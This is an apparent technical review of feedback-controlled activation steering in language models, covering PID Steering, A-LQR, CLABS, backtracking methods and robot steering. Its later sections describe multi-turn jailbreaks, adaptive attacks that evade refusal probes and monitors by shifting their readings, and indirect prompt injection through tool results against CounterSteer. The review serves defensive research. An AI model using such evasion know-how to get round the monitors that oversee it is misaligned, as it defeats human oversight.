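The integral term removes the error but first overshoots the target, because the sum of early errors takes several layers to shrink. A derivative term, K_d(e(k) − e(k−1)), is meant to limit the overshoot by weakening the steering while the error is falling fast, but it needs careful tuning. In this example, setting K_d to 0.2 raises the overshoot from 0.26 to 0.38, because the error falls more slowly and more of it accumulates in the sum.

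### How PID Steering makes its vectors

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. PID Steering combines the three terms into one steering vector for each layer:

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i[r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d[r(k) − r(k−1)]

Here r(k) is the difference in means at layer k between training prompts with and without the desired behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues treat r(k) as the controller's error. On that reading, a method that adds a multiple of r(k) at each layer is a proportional controller with K_i and K_d set to zero. They put Activation Addition, directional ablation and Mean-AcT (which adds a difference-in-means vector at each layer) in this class and conclude that all three leave a steady-state error.

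There are two ways to calculate r(k). The simpler one records every layer's averages from the unsteered model. The sequential one steers the undesired training prompts at the first layer, measures the average difference that remains at the second, uses it to set the steering there, and repeats this process through the last layer.

To check the theory, the researchers applied the sequential version to an untrained model with 150 layers and to Qwen2.5-3B. They tracked how much of the initial average error remained at each layer. With the proportional term alone, the error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot smaller.

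### When the controller is stable

The theory describes the average error by

e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

where A(k) is a matrix giving layer k's response to a small change in its input. With A = 1 and u = Ke, this is the one-number equation above. The disturbance w(k) comes from differences among the training pairs and from curvature in the layer's response.

A controller is stable if the effect of the starting error fades and a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded error. If no layer magnifies a small change by more than a factor of M, a proportional controller is stable when q = M|1 − K_p| is below 1, because the error then shrinks at every layer apart from what the disturbance w adds. With an integral term, the published condition is q + MK_i < 1. For K_p = 1, the paper gives a limit on K_i of 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B and about 0.14 for Gemma-2-2B. These limits imply that some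 layers may magnify a change by about four times in the 9B model and seven times in the 2B model.

The result assumes that layers respond roughly linearly near the desired average. Even then, the integral term can cancel only disturbances in directions the layer's response can reach, and it cancels them completely only if w and A settle to constant values. They seem unlikely to settle over only a few dozen layers that all do different things.

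The proof for the integral term also contains a sign error. The condition is still correct for a single number passing through identical layers that respond positively to a push, but it depends only on the size of the response, not its sign. With A = −0.5, K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.5, q + MK_i is only 0.25, yet the error grows without limit. The negative response reverses the control direction, which makes any feedback controller fail. Nguyen and colleagues report a positive response along the initial error in their experiments, so the problem may be rare in practice. Still, the condition can guide the choice of gains but doesn't guarantee stability.

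### PID Steering's results on toxicity

The main test used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to write something offensive. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations according to a trained classifier, then according to a language model acting as judge:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.2 / 13.4 | 5.8 / 15.0 |
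| Mean-AcT | 1.1 / 5.2 | 1.8 / 6.6 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.7 / 3.2 | 1.2 / 5.1 |
| PID Steering, sequential | 0.5 / 2.9 | 0.7 / 4.4 |

The paper's claim of an eightfold reduction in toxicity under both measures holds only for the classifier. According to the judge, toxicity fell about 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama. The judge's scores also suggest that sequential calculation helped more than the integral and derivative terms did. On Gemma, sequential calculation reduced toxicity by 2.0 percentage points, and the extra terms reduced it by a further 0.3.

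The integral term seems useful. Raising K_i from 0 to 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B cut toxicity sharply, and further increases made little difference. Steering slightly reduced general knowledge, lowering MMLU scores by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

### A-LQR measures each input

Skifstad, Yang and Chou presented A-LQR at ICML 2026 in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. It is based on the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a method from around 1960 for controlling a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state and the push applied to it. The designer chooses a weight Q for squared errors and a weight R for squared pushes, and LQR finds the pushes that minimize the weighted total.

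When only one push remains and the layer passes errors on unchanged, LQR minimizes Q(e − u)² + Ru². The minimum is at u = Qe/(Q + R), so the push closes half the gap when Q = R and a fifth of it when R = 4Q. With many layers, LQR computes the gains backwards from the last layer, so each gain reflects how later layers will magnify or shrink the push. PID Steering's three constants cannot reflect this.

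A transformer layer isn't linear, so A-LQR approximates it near a typical activation h̄:

layer(h̄ + δ) ≈ layer(h̄) + Aδ

The matrix A is the layer's Jacobian, which lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Calculating it for every new token would be far too slow, so A-LQR calculates it once, at the average activations of the desired training prompts, and reuses it for every input.

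That shortcut works only if a layer's Jacobian stays similar across inputs, which is the "local linearity" of the title. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians per layer on Gemma-2-2B, scoring from 0 to 1 how closely their strongest directions match. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, the middle layers scored around 0.5. The approximation is therefore weakest in the middle layers, where many steering methods are applied.

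A-LQR's setpoint at each layer is β* = λμ, where μ is the length of that layer's difference-in-means vector and λ is a strength that the user chooses. With v as the unit-length direction, the push is

u = (β* − v·h)Kv

The number in brackets is the error measured on the current input, so a prompt that starts further from the setpoint is steered more strongly. Kv is a fixed vector computed in advance by LQR, and it can point in a different direction from v if that moves later layers with a smaller edit. At every layer, the method reads and edits only the final token's activation.

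The setpoint treats a projection of zero as meaningful, a weakness that Marshall and colleagues noticed in directional ablation. Suppose desired examples have an average projection of 5 and undesired ones have an average of 3. The gap μ is 2, so λ = 1 sets a target of 2, which is even further from the desired average than the undesired examples are. A user can tune λ to compensate, but the right value could differ between layers. The same λ also has different effects on different concepts. Steering story openings towards football and church at once with λ = 1 produced stories of which 61% were relevant to football and 18% to church.

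A-LQR is a proportional controller with a carefully chosen gain and no integral term, so by Nguyen and colleagues' argument it should leave a steady-state error. Any positive penalty on the size of the steering intervention makes it stop short of the target by design.

### The tracking bound

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the activations can stray from a reference trajectory, meaning one reference activation for each layer. In simplified form, suppose that each layer and its controller together shrink a deviation to at most a fraction c of its size, and that each layer adds at most η of new error. Then

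deviation at layer k ≤ c^(k−1) × (starting deviation) + η/(1 − c)

If c = 0.5 and η = 0.2, for instance, the first term soon vanishes and the deviation can't stay above 0.4. The full bound allows c and η to vary by layer. New error comes from curvature that the linear approximation misses and from the use of averaged activations, which aren't a path the model would follow.

The curvature part of the bound grows with the square of the deviation, so the bound is tight near the reference and loose far from it. The researchers estimated the curvature as the largest value they observed in sample runs, but an unusual prompt could produce a larger one.

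The theorem also does not limit the error of the steering law that the toxicity and truthfulness tests use. It covers a controller that corrects the whole deviation, using −K(h − h̄), whereas the steering law corrects only the part along v and lets the rest pass to the next layer. The experiment that checks the bound also tracks whole activations, so although it supports the linear approximation, it does not establish a limit on the steering law's error.

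### Toxicity, truthfulness and cost

Skifstad and colleagues also built a comparison method, Setpoint-PID (S-PID), a PID controller that uses A-LQR's setpoint and measures the error on the current input. They tested it alongside the original PID Steering on RealToxicityPrompts, with five runs of 1,000 prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of toxic continuations, then perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model. A large rise in perplexity usually means the text has become unnatural.

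| Model | No steering | PID Steering | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.40 / 9 | 1.50 / 13 | 0.04 / 192 | 0.04 / 12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 / 9 | 0.86 / 8 | 0.80 / 12 | 0.18 / 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 3.40 / 9 | 0.34 / 13 | 0.66 / 376 | 0.12 / 22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 / 7 | 0.70 / 8 | 0.66 / 8 | 0.12 / 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.26 / 8 | 0.96 / 8 | 0.20 / 9 | 0.14 / 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 / 8 | 3.52 / 9 | 0.60 / 8 | 0.12 / 9 |
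| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72 / 9 | – | 0.28 / 9 | 0.22 / 9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.64 / 8 | – | 2.32 / 7 | 1.12 / 8 |

A-LQR had the lowest toxicity on every model, tying with S-PID on the smallest. Its advantage over S-PID was small on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-32B, and A-LQR cut toxicity only fivefold on the 70-billion-parameter model. PID Steering did not help on Qwen-2.5-14B, but a competing team ran it and may not have found its best settings.

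The text generated with S-PID broke down on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B, where a weaker setting would have been a fairer comparison. The breakdown on Qwen-2.5-3B also shows why perplexity is worth reporting. The paper's other measure of text quality, the share of distinct word pairs, improved from 0.67 to 0.84, but random words would also score well on it.

The team measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. ODESteer is the input-dependent method with the curved score described earlier.

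| Model | No steering | ODESteer | S-PID | A-LQR | Change in MMLU with A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 51 | 58 | 58 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 64 | 58 | 68 | −3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 42 | 60 | 52 | 61 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46 | 62 | 63 | 64 | +0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41 | 59 | 60 | 64 | −1.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 53 | 72 | 61 | 76 | −7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 55 | – | 79 | 85 | −7.4 |

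(The table omits PID Steering because its published scores for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B are identical to the second decimal place, which suggests a copying error.)

The gains are large, but the two models that gained most from A-LQR also lost more than 7 points on MMLU. It is unclear how far the gains would extend to new questions, because the team apparently didn't hold any questions out. The vectors came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, and the test used the open-ended version, which contains the same questions.

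A-LQR slows generation by roughly a quarter to a third. On Llama-3-8B, speed fell from 47 to 34 tokens per second, while Activation Addition caused no measurable slowdown. Calculating the Jacobians takes about 30% more memory than running the model alone, and storing the gain matrices takes 2 GB for Llama-3-8B and 4.7 GB for Qwen-2.5-14B. Much of this storage looks avoidable, because for a single concept Kv is one fixed vector per layer. A developer could compute these vectors in advance and store about half a megabyte for the 8B model.

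### Is PID Steering a feedback controller?

Skifstad and colleagues say that PID Steering is effectively open-loop because it relies on control signals computed offline. PID Steering's own equations support this claim. Both parts of r(k) are averages over training prompts, and u(k) depends only on these averages, so every vector is fixed before a user types a new prompt.

The consequence is easy to derive for the version that adds u(k). Take an ordinary prompt with activation h and a hostile one with activation h′. Both get the same push, so if the layer responds linearly, the push cancels out of the difference between them:

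h′(k+1) − h(k+1) = A(k)[h′(k) − h(k)]

No choice of K_p, K_i or K_d changes how far the hostile prompt ends up from the ordinary one. If the hostile prompt starts 3 units further from the target and the layers pass changes on unmodified, it also finishes 3 units further away. A controller that measured that prompt's own error and halved it at each layer would reduce the extra 3 units to less than 0.1 in five layers.

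Nguyen and colleagues have a case for calling their design closed-loop. In their analysis, the system under control is the average activation of the undesired training prompts. The sequential version of PID Steering steers that average, measures the result at the next layer and sets the next push from the remaining error. This is a feedback loop, but it runs only during calibration, before the model goes into use. The simpler version has no feedback loop, because its averages come from the unsteered model and don't respond to the pushes. The stability theory assumes that the averages do respond, so it fits only the sequential version.

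Directional ablation is a partial exception because its formula depends on the current activation. But when PID Steering supplies the vector, the integral and derivative terms still contain only training averages.

Other researchers mostly use "open-loop" and "closed-loop" as Skifstad and colleagues do. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robot models, calls a constant steering coefficient open-loop and defines closed-loop steering by an error measured at each time step. *Closing the Loop*, which adapts PID Steering to music generation, distinguishes a "spatial" version from a "temporal" one. It uses "closed-loop" for the temporal version, which adjusts its strength as the music unfolds.

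PID Steering is best understood as a way to make better fixed vectors. Its integral term removes steady-state error from the average over training prompts, but an individual prompt can still miss the target by any amount.

### Shifted and hostile inputs

Nguyen and colleagues don't test PID Steering on inputs chosen to differ from its training data. Both papers include a benchmark that measures how well steering removes a model's refusals, but this doesn't test whether steering withstands attack.

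There is somewhat more evidence for A-LQR. Its developers tested toxicity vectors made from RealToxicityPrompts on a different dataset, Jigsaw's toxic comments. Toxic continuations fell from 7.2% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 5.9% to 0.6% on Qwen-2.5-3B, with similar results on other models. The vectors clearly transferred, but this test compared A-LQR only with no steering, so a fixed vector might have transferred just as well.

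They also tested the controller's tracking on three small models, using jailbreak-style prompts and Japanese prompts with a reference trajectory from a prompt about code. The theoretical bound became looser because the linear approximation was less accurate, but the actual tracking error stayed stable. This is encouraging evidence about the controller's tracking, but it doesn't show that the models' answers improved, and the jailbreak prompts weren't designed to defeat A-LQR.

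A further experiment used only the most toxic prompts from the original collection, which oppose the steering more strongly. On Llama-3-8B, 40% of unsteered continuations were toxic. A-LQR left 13% at λ = 1 and 1.3% at λ = 2.5, while the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.69 to 0.55. S-PID was more effective at low strengths, leaving 2.7% at λ = 1 with a similar loss of variety, but its text became incoherent at higher strengths. A-LQR may have left 13% because it stopped short of its setpoint, as expected from its penalty on pushes, or because the model wrote toxic text even at the setpoint. The readings at each layer would show which happened, and an integral term would help only in the first case.

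The comparison between S-PID and PID Steering comes closest to isolating the value of measuring each input. S-PID had much lower toxicity on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B without a large rise in perplexity, and about the same toxicity on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. However, the two methods also have different setpoints, which could account for the improvement.

A cleaner experiment would record the average vector that A-LQR adds at each layer on its training prompts, then use those averages as fixed steering vectors. If the fixed version matched A-LQR on ordinary prompts but did worse on reworded or hostile ones, the difference would be due to feedback. If both versions failed on those prompts, the more likely cause would be the direction v, or a reading that no longer tracks the model's behaviour.

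## Correcting the steering as the text is generated

The controllers in the previous section make all their corrections before the model picks each token and keep no record of earlier tokens, so they treat one bad reading and a fifty-token drift the same way. A controller that runs across tokens can keep such a record and steer more often the longer a drift lasts. But it reads each token only after the model has written it, so unwanted text may already be on the user's screen when the correction starts.

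### Choosing which tokens to steer

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues introduced Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) in *Right Token, Right Time* in November 2026. CLABS always adds the same push and controls only how often it does so, whereas PID Steering sets the size of the push at each layer. They reasoned that many tokens already align with the target, and that pushing those tokens makes the text less fluent for little benefit.

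CLABS first standardises the projection:

z = (v·h − μ)/σ

Here v points towards the wanted behaviour, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the projection on a set of calibration texts. A reading of −1 is therefore one standard deviation below the usual level. With a setpoint z*, the error and its running average are

e = z* − z
ē ← (1 − β)ē + βe

The published setting, β = 0.2, averages over roughly the last five tokens. The two errors then set the probability of steering the current token:

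p = p₀ + κₚe + κᵢē, kept between 0 and 1

CLABS decides at random whether to add the push. The gains κₚ and κᵢ set how strongly the probability of adding it responds to the current error and to the recent average, respectively. The designer tunes p₀ so that the method steers a chosen share of tokens, called the budget.

The running average makes the correction respond more strongly to a lasting drift than to a brief dip. An error that stays at 1 eventually raises the probability by κₚ + κᵢ. If the error flips between 1 and −1 at every token, its values nearly cancel in the average, and with β = 0.2 the correction is only κₚ + 0.11κᵢ in size.

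### A worked example of drift

Eshraghi and colleagues analyse CLABS with a simple linear model of how steering one token affects the next reading:

next z = φz + (1 − φ)b + gm + noise

φ is the share of the current reading that carries over, b is the level the reading would settle at without steering, g is the effect of one push, and m is 1 if CLABS steers the token and 0 if it doesn't. A gate that steers a constant share p of tokens settles on average at z = b + gp/(1 − φ). With feedback, the average error settles at

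e = [(1 − φ)(z* − b) − gp₀] / [1 − φ + g(κₚ + κᵢ)]

As an illustration, take φ = 0.8, g = 0.5, p₀ = 0.2, κₚ = 0.2, κᵢ = 0.4 and a setpoint of 0. These numbers don't come from a real model, and the paper's experiments test behaviour and fluency without any attacks. On ordinary text, where b = −1, the feedback gate steers 32% of tokens. The table compares it with a gate held at 32% as the context pulls b down:

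| Unsteered level b | Error, gate held at 32% | Share steered with feedback | Error with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2 | 32% | 0.2 |
| −3 | 2.2 | 80% | 1.0 |
| −5 | 4.2 | 100% | 2.5 |

When b falls from −1 to −3, the fixed gate's error grows by 2 and the feedback gate's by 0.8. Once b reaches about −3.8, the feedback gate is steering every token and can't steer any more. Each further one-unit drop in b then adds one unit of error, as it does for the fixed gate. Steering every token raises the reading by 2.5 at most, so a long enough run of hostile examples could still outweigh the steering vector.

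Some error remains even before the gate saturates because CLABS uses a running average of the errors, which falls to zero when they do, unlike the running sum in an ordinary integral term. But a sum would keep growing while the gate was saturated, and CLABS would go on steering long after the hostile text had ended. The average avoids this because old errors mostly drop out of it within a few tokens.

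### Whether the loop is stable

Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the average error settles if

0 ≤ φ − gκₚ < 1 and gκᵢ < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκₚ)/β

The first condition stops the response to the current error from overshooting the setpoint. The second limits the response to past errors, and a longer memory (a smaller β) loosens that limit. The illustration easily meets both conditions. With β = 0.2, φ − gκₚ is 0.7, and gκᵢ is 0.2, below its limit of 15.3.

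The proof assumes that p stays strictly between 0 and 1, which seems unlikely in the experiments, where κₚ is 1 and a change of one standard deviation in the reading is enough to take p from 0 to 1. If the readings are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of about 1, at most 38% of them fall within a range that narrow. For the other tokens, the gate would be fully open or fully shut. The limits on p prevent the swings from growing forever, but the theorem guarantees little about the published controller.

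### Results on toxicity and emotion

The experiments steered two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, toward less toxic, more fearful or sadder text. The steering direction combined ten features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The methods all used the same direction, layer and strength, and differed only in which tokens they steered.

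CLABS and a simpler gate without memory that steers the tokens with the lowest projections changed behaviour the most at every budget. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of steering the same number of random tokens. On the two emotions, CLABS steered about half the tokens and got 89–92% of the effect of steering all of them.

A further test on Gemma shows how much each part of the controller contributes when all versions steer half the tokens. The first column of numbers is the fall in a classifier's toxicity score:

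| Version | Fall in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 8.4 |
| Constant probability | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from responding to the current token. Memory adds 0.03, which is not much more than the standard deviation of 0.02 between runs.

The toxicity vector also damaged ordinary answers less when CLABS chose the tokens. On 200 general instructions, steering 80% of tokens raised Gemma's perplexity from 23 to 27 with CLABS and to 40 with random choice. Fear was harder to add without harming the answers. With 80% of tokens steered, a judge model preferred the fear-steered answers to unsteered ones only 41% of the time with CLABS and 39% with random choice.

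These tests don't measure the advantage in the worked example, where feedback steers more when the context is hostile. The researchers tuned each method to the same budget and tested it on prompts from the same sources as the tuning prompts, and the share of tokens steered stayed within 4 percentage points of the target. To test this advantage, they could tune both gates on ordinary prompts, then run them on hostile prompts without changing the settings. The feedback gate should steer more of the hostile text, and the readings would show when it saturates.

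### Feedback against multi-turn jailbreaks

A June 2026 master's thesis at California Polytechnic State University tested feedback-controlled steering against attacks. It used sparse-autoencoder features to make Gemma 2 2B refuse more often, and adjusted the steering in real time during conversations. The attacks came from the Generative Offensive Agent Tester (GOAT), in which another language model tries to talk the target into complying over several turns.

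The controller raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 29.2% to 48%, while the share of harmless multi-turn prompts the model failed to comply with rose only from 2.1% to 3.3%. That is a useful gain, but more than half of the attacks still worked. The thesis is under embargo until 2029, and its public abstract compares the controller only with the unsteered model, so fixed steering might have done as well. The attacking model adapted to the target's replies but was not designed to defeat the controller.

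The choice of measurement matters especially when steering is corrected during generation. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, use a harmfulness detector to switch on refusal steering, but run it only once per prompt because tokens written after a harmful prompt also score as harmful. A gate that checked every token would keep switching on and push all of the model's output towards refusal. Even a polite refusal to discuss a weapon is about a weapon, so the harmfulness score may not fall when the steering succeeds, and the controller would then have no signal to stop. It would do better to measure whether the model is refusing or complying.

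### The effect of late readings

CLABS gets its reading immediately from a single dot product, which takes about a millionth of the computation needed to run the model for one token. Judging whether text is harmful usually takes longer, because the first few words of a harmful passage can look harmless. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) measured this delay on 813 unsafe responses. Its detector caught 84% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate, taking a median of 5 tokens from the start of the unsafe part. With false alarms cut to 1%, the median rose to about 8 tokens, and two other detectors took 12 and 17.

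Late readings limit how strongly a controller can respond. In the linear model above, with φ = 0.8 and the running average switched off, the loop is stable as long as gκₚ is below 1.8. If each reading arrives five tokens late, that limit drops to about 0.39. Above it, the controller keeps reacting to errors it has already corrected, and the text swings between too much and too little steering in a cycle of about 16 tokens. At their respective stability limits, the delayed controller could cancel only about two-thirds of a lasting shift, while a controller without the delay could cancel 90%.

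A smaller gain can prevent the swings, but it can't undo what the model has already written. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) notes that when a chat window shows text as the model generates it, the user may see harmful text before a monitor stops it. The early tokens also stay in the context and can make the model more likely to continue with the same answer.

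### Going back to rewrite the text

*Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by deleting the latest tokens and writing them again. Its method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), uses small classifiers on 24 attention heads, which are parallel parts of the model's attention layers. After each token, FASB averages the classifiers' estimates of the probability that the answer is going wrong. If the average passes a threshold, FASB deletes the last 10 tokens and steers the rest of the answer, with a strength proportional to that average.

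FASB makes this correction only once. It sets the steering strength at the moment of detection, then steers the rest of the answer without taking further readings.

The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, with the same kind of combined score as in the A-LQR tests:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 |
| Fixed push on every answer | 76.1 |
| FASB, deciding from the question alone | 72.6 |
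| FASB without backtracking | 62.1 |
| FASB | 80.6 |
| FASB, going back to the start of the answer | 81.6 |
| Writing the whole answer, then starting again if needed | 82.0 |

Removing backtracking lowers the score by 18 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering after a deviation is too late, because the version without backtracking scores below the unsteered model.

Their other results cast doubt on that comparison. With the detection threshold raised to 0.8 or 0.9, FASB should rarely steer, so it should score close to the unsteered baseline of 66.5, but it scored 54.9 at both settings. The baseline may therefore come from a different test set-up. If 54.9 is the fairer baseline, late steering still helped, though far less than steering with backtracking.

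The threshold also affects how early FASB acts. At 0.4, the threshold that produced the score of 80.6, about three-quarters of the detections came within the first 10 tokens. FASB doesn't check until the tenth token, so in those cases it went back to the start and steered the whole answer. At 0.6, only 6% of detections came that early, and the score fell to 63.3. Late detection is a better explanation for the fall than excessive steering, which Cheng and colleagues suggest, because FASB steers fewer answers at a higher threshold and starts steering them later.

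Some evidence suggests that FASB also works on unfamiliar questions. With the same classifiers and vectors, a multiple-choice score rose from 49.5 to 59.3 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 67.6 on TriviaQA. A fixed push reached 56.5 and 66.5, so most of the gain came from the direction. None of these questions were written to defeat the steering.

### Hiding text until it has been checked

Backtracking protects the user only if the deleted text was never shown. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the latest 40 tokens hidden while a separate guard model checks them. If the guard finds a problem, the system deletes the hidden tokens, restores the model's earlier state and tries again, up to five times. *CARE* doesn't use activation steering to change the output, but the same buffer would work with a steering vector.

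One test on Qwen2.5-7B lowered the probability of tokens that an uncensored version of the model favoured. Applying this to every answer cut the share of harmful responses from 12.3% to 6.6%, but made the answers almost worthless. Applying it only after the guard raised an alarm cut the share to 4.6%, and the answers still won about half of their comparisons with a reference model's answers.

The best method, which has the model write a short self-criticism before continuing, made users wait an average of 57 tokens, or about a second and a half at 40 tokens per second. A longer buffer reduced harmful responses to around 1% but increased the wait to about 120 tokens. With a short buffer, extra retries stopped reducing harmful responses at about 4.5%. This may be because the answer had often gone wrong before the buffered text began, so each retry started from text that already led towards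 harm.

When an AI agent's text triggers an action, any check on the buffered text has to finish before the action runs. Rewriting the text afterward won't unsend an email or restore a deleted file.

### Feedback control of robots

A controller can measure a robot's behaviour directly, which it cannot do with a language model's. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (June 2026), Babu, Kotevska and colleagues steered one such model, OpenVLA, to move a simulated robot arm higher or faster. They set the activations of 10 neurons linked to words such as "up" and "forward", and measured the arm's height or speed at each step.

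They compared constant strengths with two feedback controllers. One is a PID controller that sets the strength between 0 and 20 according to the error. The other is a small network trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which improves through trial and error, with rewards for both the steered trait and completing the task. These are averages over the four groups of tasks in the LIBERO benchmark:

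| Steering | Height steering: height (m), tasks completed | Speed steering: speed (cm/s), tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79, 71% | 14.2, 71% |
| Constant, 5 | 0.79, 71% | 14.4, 72% |
| Constant, 10 | 0.79, 71% | 14.1, 58% |
| Constant, 20 | 0.76, 27% | 12.3, 2% |
| PID | 0.79, 71% | 14.3, 73% |
| RL | 0.79, 74% | 14.2, 76% |

Babu and colleagues emphasise that feedback preserved task success while strong constant steering destroyed it. But the feedback controllers also left the average height and speed almost unchanged, so the robot may have succeeded mainly because the controllers had so little effect. Averages include the time the arm spends grasping objects near the table, and the researchers prefer measures that exclude low or slow movement. The PID controller's results on those measures were also within about 2% of the unsteered ones.

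The PID controller's small effect is puzzling. The target speed was 30 cm/s, so the error was about 16. With the published gain of 4, the controller should have calculated a strength of 64 and stayed at its limit of 20, where constant steering nearly always failed. The strengths it actually applied must have been much smaller, perhaps because the controller used different units.

A second benchmark, BridgeData V2, provides better evidence. Constant steering at 20 raised the average speed from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s but cut task success from 40% to 15%. The RL controller reached 21.4 cm/s with 49% success, and the PID controller reached 18.9 cm/s with 46%. When steering for height, both feedback controllers matched constant steering on the researchers' measure of time spent high up, again without reducing task success.

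Varying the steering strength helps in tasks such as putting a mug in a microwave. With constant steering, the robot lifted the mug too high and hit the top of the microwave. The RL controller steered less while the mug was going in. But sudden changes in strength can make the arm swing back and forth, and the derivative term in the PID controller is meant to damp this motion.

The RL controller needs separate training for each task, in a simulator that can detect whether the robot succeeded. It also needs a good starting point: when training began from random settings instead of the PID controller's output, task success fell from 75% to 65%, below the unsteered model. These results are therefore little evidence of how a trained controller would handle a task it wasn't trained on. Chatbots constantly get new tasks, and they have no equivalent of a simulator that reliably detects whether an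 answer was safe.

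## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

The studies in the previous two sections didn't test any feedback method against an attacker who knew how it worked. The thesis on multi-turn jailbreaks came closest, with an attacking model that adapted to the target's replies. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) defines an adaptive attack as one that also exploits knowledge of the monitor guarding the model, so an attacker who only adapts to the model, for example by rephrasing a request after each refusal, doesn't qualify. A defence can withstand that kind of attacker and still fail against one who knows how the defence works, as most of the defences tested by Nasr and colleagues did.

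### The measurement as a second target

An attacker facing steering of fixed strength has to overcome the steering itself. If a feedback controller sets the strength, the attacker can also target the controller's measurement, because an input that makes that measurement too high weakens the steering.

Suppose an attacker can lower the trait directly by at most D and can also make the reading too high by at most N. In the earlier one-number example, the trait falls by D under a fixed push. Under feedback with gain K, an attacker who does both at once lowers it by

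(D + KN)/(1 + K)

With K = 9 and D = 3, the trait falls by 0.3 if the attacker can't shift the reading at all (N = 0). It falls by 3 if N = 3, the same as with a fixed push, and by 3.9 if N = 4. The two designs do equally well when N = D, whatever the gain, so feedback protects better than a fixed push only if the reading is harder to shift than the trait. Tests on ordinary inputs can't show whether it is, because nobody chose those inputs to shift the reading.

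A gate fails more abruptly, because it applies no steering to an attack that is disguised well enough. AdaSteer's variable strength and activation capping are also vulnerable, because both depend on a projection that the attacker can try to influence.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests adaptive attacks on a probe that reads the first few tokens of an answer and halts generation if the model seems to be complying with a harmful request. On a Llama model, the probe stopped every attack of two adaptive types. It caught only 65% of the attacks selected for their low probe scores, and 30% of those attacks succeeded, even though the attacker had only 21 candidates to choose from each time. On a Mistral model, the probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

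Another attack in the same study targeted the short stretch of text that the probe reads. It succeeded 52.5% of the time on Mistral and never on Llama. The Llama result doesn't show a complete defence, because the probe also halted every harmless answer in the comparison set and so wasn't distinguishing attacks from anything else.

A designer could either keep part of the measurement secret or use no measurement at all. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, the monitor depends on a secret key, and attackers who know the algorithm have to practise on a copy with a different key. The study leaves out attackers who can query the real monitor, who might learn enough from its responses to evade it without the key.

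### Steering only the text that outsiders can write

Mark Russinovich of Microsoft takes that second option in *CounterSteer*, a September 2026 paper that probably contains the most thorough test so far of a steering defence against attackers who know about it. AI agents use tools such as email search or a web browser and then read the results. The defence protects them against indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page in the hope that an agent will obey them. The attacker can't change the user's message or the system prompt.

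CounterSteer adds the same push to every token of every tool result, whether or not the text contains an attack. With v again scaled to length one and pointing towards "follow this text as an instruction", the edit is

h ← |h| · (h − ασv)/|h − ασv|

Here σ is the standard deviation of the projection onto v in the data used to fit v. The fraction is the steered activation scaled to length one, and multiplying it by |h| restores the original length. The edit therefore turns the activation away from v without changing its length.

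For example, take an activation of length 10 with a projection of 6 onto v, and a push ασ of 4. Subtracting 4v lowers the projection to 2 and the length to about 8.2. Rescaling to the original length raises the projection to about 2.4. An activation twice as long, with a projection of 12, ends with a projection of about 8.9. As a share of the activation's length, the projection falls from 60% to 24% in the first case but only to 45% in the second. The same push therefore has less effect on longer activations.

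The edit applies at three layers while the model reads the tool result. It doesn't apply to the user's message or the tokens the model generates, though those tokens depend on the edited results stored in the cache. The control is open-loop because v and α are fixed and nothing measures how much a token resembles an instruction.

### Finding a direction that controls the behaviour

Russinovich fits a separate vector for each model in five steps:

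1. Build pairs of episodes that differ in one respect, such as how forceful the planted text is or whether the user has authorised the agent to follow it. Record the activations over the planted text.
2. At each layer, subtract the average activation for episodes in which the model resisted the text from the average for those in which it obeyed.
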